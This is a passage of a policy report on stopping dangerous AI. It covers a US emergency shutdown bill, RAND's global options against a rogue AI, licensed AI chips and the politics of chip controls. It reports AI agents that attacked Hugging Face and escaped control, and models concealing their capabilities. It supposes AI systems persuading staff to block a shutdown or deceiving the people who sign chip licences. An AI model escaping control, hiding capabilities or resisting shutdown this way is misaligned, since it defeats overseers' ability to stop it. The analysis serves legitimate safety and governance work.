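FindLaw asks how anyone will know if models become really good at concealing what they can do. The bill counts concealment as a covered incident, but nobody can report an incident they have not noticed. Independent evaluation, which California recommends and the FRONTIER Act would require, could help somewhat.

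Officials might also abuse the power. Thierer thinks the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. The dispute over Claude supports this concern, because a federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. An emergency order involves three officials, all of whom work for the president. The definition of loss of control is also so broad that they could probably find an example in any large developer's records.

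Supporters can reply that the government already uses less suitable laws to stop models. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5. The bill would at least require a specific finding and a report to Congress, and allow a challenge in court. But it would not repeal the export powers, so officials who disliked its safeguards could keep using those powers instead. Congress could add another safeguard by making an order expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it.

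An off switch could become a target. Criminals who wanted to hurt 500 hospitals that relied on the same AI system might find it easier to trigger a shutdown than to attack each hospital. The bill does not give the government a remote button, so the criminals would have to break into the developer's systems or fool its staff with a forged order. This weakness already exists because developers can turn off their own services. New rules would make it worse if they led companies to build a faster switch that fewer people controlled. A company could require two employees to approve a shutdown, but that would also make it easier for a persuasive AI system to block the shutdown.

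Thierer also warns that companies might do no more than the law requires, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". He has a point, since nothing in the bill is as demanding as OpenAI's own 30-minute rule. But a legal minimum can still improve the companies with the weakest controls. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that it would help the industry too. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said in the sponsors' press release, predicting that developers with good controls would win customers their competitors could not. If he is right, developers already have a commercial reason to build good controls, but a law would still matter for those that don't build them.

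Foreign and openly released models are the hardest to deal with. Nobody can recall published weights, so requiring a developer to be able to stop every copy would effectively ban publication. Lieu's bill might not apply to a company that only offers weights for download, because it refers to hosted services and "similar" mechanisms. Homeland Security must consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions, but the bill does not require it to reach a particular conclusion. The department could investigate abroad only as far as other laws allow, and it would have little power over a Chinese developer with no business in the United States.

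A national off switch is much more useful against a particular system that has gone wrong than against a capability that many systems share. If one company's agents have escaped its control, shutting down their model helps even though thousands of other models keep running. But criminals who want to misuse a capability can switch to a foreign or downloaded model that has it, as they could have done after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

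## Stopping AI everywhere: RAND's emergency options and licensed chips

If an AI system has copied itself onto computers in other countries, a national shutdown order cannot reach those copies. Governments could then try to destroy or isolate them. They could also prepare by requiring AI chips to stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run.

### The emergency options

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer considered an emergency in which an AI had spread around the world or was about to, posed an imminent catastrophic danger, and could keep going without human maintainers. He examined three options that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and left out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres.

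The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may well have this protection. Long power lines would be much more exposed. People could lose their electricity while the AI kept running in shielded buildings with backup power, or restarted from stored copies.

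Each explosion also strongly affects only a fairly small area, roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake this for an attack and retaliate. He points out that if the authorities knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power there instead.

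Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate, but each copy could keep running where it was. Vermeer considered disrupting the systems that direct internet traffic and look up addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchanges. The address system would probably be the easiest target for the United States, because American organisations run most of its central servers. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so lookups would mostly continue for about a day. An AI might not need the system anyway, since its main purpose is to let people use names instead of numbers.

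Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough, but it has more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks nobody could disconnect all of it in time. Closing the busiest exchanges and cables would slow the AI down, but it would also seriously harm banks, emergency services and industry. People would then have to find and delete the remaining copies of the AI without the internet to coordinate their work.

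The third option is to release software that attacks the AI. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the AI needed. Another would search for copies of the AI and delete them. This second type could run on whole data centres, while the AI might have only the computers it could seize. But a program able to beat a very capable AI might need so much independence that people could not control it either, and restricting it for safety might make it too weak to win.

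| Option | What it would halt | What would survive | Harm to people | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Unshielded electronics and parts of the power grid | Shielded machines and stored copies | Long power cuts and a risk of nuclear war | Probably not viable |
| Internet shutdown | Much of the AI's spread and coordination | Copies already running, and some connections | Severe disruption of essential services | Very difficult, and would contain the AI at best |
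| Disruptive software | Copies that it could reach and defeat | Copies that it could not | Lost computing power, and perhaps a second AI out of control | More likely to work than the others, but speculative |

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, so preventing that situation matters most. He reaches this conclusion partly because of the options he chose to study. If many countries planned a shutdown of data centres together, it might work better than anything one country could improvise, and he recommends such planning.

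He is also much more confident about stopping a system in a known place. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes him as telling Scientific American that "you literally unplug a cable", whereas doing the same worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do". The difference in difficulty may be smaller for a frontier model, because it needs so much hardware that it could run in far fewer places than a computer worm.

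### Egypt's five days offline

Governments have shut down the internet within their own borders many times. Egypt did so for five days during the protests of January 2011. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at $18 million a day, or about $90 million in total (Associated Press, *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says*, 2011).

Egypt could do this because its government controlled the connections through which the internet entered the country and most service providers obeyed its orders. But according to Radsch (2011), one provider, Noor, which had about 8 percent of the market and served large international companies, stayed online through 30 January.

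The shutdown disconnected Egypt but left the rest of the internet working. An AI running in Frankfurt would have lost only its connections to Egypt. A copy on a computer in Cairo could have kept running as long as it had electricity, although it could not have communicated with copies abroad. No government has as much control over the world's internet connections as Egypt's government had over Egypt's.

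The OECD's figure is also a minimum. According to the OECD statement reproduced in *The economic impact of shutting down Internet and mobile phone services* (Werthein, 2011), the figure covers only lost revenue from telephone and internet services. It leaves out wider damage. Brookings (2016) mentions online businesses that could not trade, and hospitals and factories that lost access to information.

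The lost revenue was worth 3 to 4 percent of Egypt's economic output. The same share of the world's output, which is about $110 trillion a year, would be $9 billion to $12 billion a day. A global shutdown today would almost certainly cost much more, because businesses and public services now rely on the internet far more than Egypt's did in 2011.

### How a licensed chip works

Licensed chips would let an authority stop computers it cannot find. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) explains that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. He therefore proposes chips that stop unless they have recently received permission to continue. Some trains similarly brake if the driver lets go of a handle.

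An earlier design, from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, has four main steps:

1. Each chip has an identity that is very difficult to change, so a licence for one chip does not work on another.
2. A regulator issues a licence, which is a small file stating which chip it is for and how much work the chip may do. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but cannot create them.
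3. The chip subtracts from its allowance as it works, and stops when none is left.
4. The owner obtains a new licence to continue. To switch the chip off, the regulator stops issuing licences for it.

In Petrie's example, a licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the basic ticks that set a chip's pace. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under a week.

The chip does not need an internet connection for any of these steps, because its owner can request a licence by email and load it by hand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using the method as an international "pause button" that would work on chips after their sale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip with an expired licence could run at reduced capacity instead of stopping completely. That might keep a hospital's most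 important services running, but a dangerous system on the same chips would also keep running.

Petrie's two designs differ mainly in how well they would resist tampering. The first changes only the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, so manufacturers might be able to add it to chips they have already sold. The second puts thousands of small circuits into each new chip, and each circuit checks for permission separately. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of the area of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022. Because each circuit is simple, engineers could check it much more thoroughly than they can check an AI model. This is similar to Carey's proposal to make obedience depend on one small verified module.

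Licensing would make two of the four conditions for a successful stop easier to meet. The authority would not have to find the chips, and the AI would have to obtain a valid licence, not just prevent people from pressing a switch. An AI with an ordinary off switch keeps running if it persuades its operators to do nothing, but one on licensed chips would stop unless its licence was renewed. However, Petrie expects most of the process to be automatic. If the authority's computers renewed every licence by default, the AI would again keep running if people did nothing.

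### A minute or a month

Suppose a licence lasts *T* hours. If the authority refuses to renew it, a system that has escaped its operator's control can run for up to *T* more hours. If the licensing service breaks down, every service on the licensed chips stops within *T* hours. A shorter licence therefore stops a dangerous system sooner but leaves less time to repair the licensing service before ordinary services stop.

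Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a very short interval to Scientific American. "Every minute, some message must come in," he said, or the system would not operate. The table compares this one-minute interval with a 30-day licence, on the assumption that owners renew long licences well before they expire.

| | One minute | 30 days |
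|---|---|---|
| Longest a lost system runs after the authority refuses renewal | 1 minute | 30 days |
| Longest licensing failure that services can survive | 1 minute | Nearly 30 days |
| Effect of a six-hour licensing failure | Every service stops for almost six hours | None |
| Minimum renewals for a million chips | About 17,000 a second | About one every 2.6 seconds |

With a one-minute licence, every service on the chips would depend on the licensing system almost as directly as on electricity. If the system worked 99.99 percent of the time, it would be down for about 53 minutes a year, and every hospital and bank that used the chips could lose service for most of that time. A 30-day licence would avoid this problem but would be almost useless against agents as fast as those that broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator control in less than 13 hours.

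Shortening the licence doesn't help people realise sooner that they should refuse to renew it. OpenAI took 23 days after the alert of 27 June to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. With a similar delay, cutting a licence from one hour to one minute would save 59 minutes out of more than three weeks.

A simple calculation suggests a length somewhere in between. Suppose the licensing service fails *λ* times a year for an average of *m* hours, and each hour in which the chips are stopped costs *C*. Suppose also that the chance of having to stop a lost system in a given year is *p*, and that such a system does *h* of harm per hour. If most failures are short and a few are long, in the pattern that statisticians call exponential, the expected loss per year is

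*p h T* + *λ m C e*^(−*T*/*m*)

The first part is the harm done by a lost system before its licence expires, and the second is the cost of failures that outlast the licence. The total is lowest when

*T* = *m* ln(*λC* / *ph*)

If the service fails ten times a year for an hour on average, and the chance of a lost system is 1 percent a year, the best licence length depends on how much harm the lost system does. If an hour of its activity does as much harm as an hour without the chips, the best length is about 6.9 hours. If it does 100 times as much, the best length falls only to about 2.3 hours. At 1,000 times as much, it reaches zero, so licences should be as short as engineers can make them.

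These numbers are invented, and a war or an attack on the licensing authority could cause much longer failures than the formula accounts for, which is a reason to prefer longer licences. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. *Resourced Authority* (2026) also separates slow online decisions about licences from fast enforcement inside the chip, so a running model never has to wait for the authority to respond.

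Licences could also vary in length. Hospitals might get a month and large training centres a few hours. The authority would then need to know which chips served hospitals, and a dangerous system that got onto those chips would be the hardest to stop.

### Supporters and Nvidia's objections

Nitzberg calls an AI kill switch "more of an aspiration than a reality", and worries that people might have to decide whether to use it before they have all the information. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, support kill switches in chips and emergency procedures for data centres. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes these measures as a fairly cheap precaution that would not be enough alone, because people might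 get no warning or might respond badly to one.

Their main proposal is to stop companies from developing more capable AI while letting people keep using today's chatbots. This would avoid much of the disruption of switching off AI that society already depends on. Companies would still lose future products, and patients might wait longer for some medicines, although the proposal would allow exceptions for medical AI under proper oversight.

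The campaign group ControlAI wants companies, governments and an international body all to have kill switches. Its paper *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes testing them by shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. This would show whether the switches worked, but much less about whether people could manage without AI, since many organisations can wait five minutes without using a fallback.

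Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. In a company post in August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that the switches would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has made a similar objection to requiring chips to report their location.

The objection is reasonable. Anyone who prevented the authority from issuing licences could stop the chips once their current licences ran out, even though Petrie's designs have no remote "off" command for a criminal to send. Licences lasting several days would give defenders a chance to restore the service, while one-minute licences would leave them almost no time to respond. Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence, so that someone who stole one party's key could not forge a licence with it alone.

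Nvidia also has a commercial interest in this, since foreign customers may not want to buy chips that an American authority could disable. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called proposed rules for tracking chips, a less intrusive measure, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who used to design computer chips, gives a different account. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster was talking about tracking chips, so his account does not show that Nvidia considers licensing equally practical.

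### What Congress wants and what exists

Congress is close to passing a bill to track exported AI chips, but it would not require an off switch in them. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Later that month, he and other lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which is meant to keep advanced chips out of China. As introduced, it required only a way to verify where chips were, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

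The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). This version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. Periodic inspections could satisfy the requirement, but Rehman argues that they should come at random or with very little notice, as nuclear inspections can.

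The Senate included the measure in its annual defence bill, along with two others on China's access to chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the last committee chairman whose approval the measure needed agreed at the start of December to include it in the final version. Both chambers still have to pass that bill, but Congress has passed an annual defence bill every year for more than half a century.

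In the same week, Nvidia said it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. This suggests that at least some tracking is practical. Tracking would help the authorities reach more data centres, because they cannot disconnect one they do not know about, but they would still need a separate way to stop the ones they find.

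The gap in their knowledge could be large. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The Act would also do nothing about chips that stay in the United States. The country had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in 2025, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

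Licensing is much less developed than tracking. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware and rated how close each was to use. Cloud companies can already record how much computing power their customers use. Licensing requires measuring and limiting a chip's work from inside the chip, which still needs research. Existing chips contain counters that could help, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner.

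Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If manufacturers started in January 2027, most chips would have them between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. In 2024, Petrie thought a basic version of his firmware design might take three months to build and that companies could deploy it within a year, but he had only limited public information about how the chips worked.

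### Older chips and tampering

Chips without a licensing mechanism would remain in use for years after new ones had it. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and all new chips are licensed from now on. After four years, the total will be 16 times as large, and the old chips will provide about 6 percent of it if none wear out. That is still as much computing power as the whole world has today. The old chips could run any model that people can run now, and better software might let them run more capable ones.

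Firmware updates could bring some older chips into the system. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install the updates or require them to do so before buying more chips. Owners who had obtained their chips illegally would have little reason to comply, and the authorities know least about those chips.

Tampering is the other main weakness. Petrie designed the hardware version chiefly to defeat a secret project with about $1 billion to spend, and treats resisting a national government as a more ambitious aim. Ansari thinks no chip needs to be completely secure against tampering because, as in nuclear inspection, it can be enough that inspectors would notice interference. The risk of detection may deter a country that fears being caught breaking an agreement, but it gives less protection against an AI that would not be deterred, or that could achieve its goal before the inspectors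 arrived.

A superintelligence might find it easier to persuade or deceive the people who hold the key that signs licences than to alter thousands of chips. *Resourced Authority* treats that key as the real source of power over the system. The chips cannot check whether somebody had a good reason to sign a licence.

### Agreement between countries

Licensed chips would stop AI everywhere only if the countries that make and use them agreed to the system. That may be fewer countries than one would expect. According to figures Gomes reports, China had about 15 percent of AI supercomputing capacity in 2025, and the United States and China together had roughly nine-tenths. An agreement between the two would cover most of the places where anyone could run a very large model, but it would not cover smaller models that run on ordinary computers.

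Neither government is likely to accept chips that only the other can switch off. They could share control by requiring signatures from both, which would let either one stop all the chips by refusing to sign. That would make a stop easy in an emergency, but it would also let each government threaten the other's economy during an unrelated dispute. If one signature were enough, each could keep its own chips running, so stopping them all would require both to agree.

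Adding more countries allows a compromise. Suppose ten countries hold keys and each has a 2 percent chance in a given year of wrongly refusing to sign, independently of the others. If a licence needs all ten signatures, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown is about 18 percent a year. If it needs only seven, four countries would have to refuse in the same year, and the chance falls to about 3 in 100,000. But four countries would also have to recognise a real danger before they could force a shutdown. In practice, refusals would not be independent, since allies often act together.

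Countries would also want proof that others were not using unlicensed chips. Ansari found that the tools an international treaty would need most, such as secure meters inside chips and proof of what a developer has trained, are among the least developed. Only a few companies can now make the most advanced chips, so a small number of governments could insist on licensing. Ansari expects this opportunity to shrink as more countries learn to make such chips, perhaps in about the time it would take to develop the tools and put them into use.
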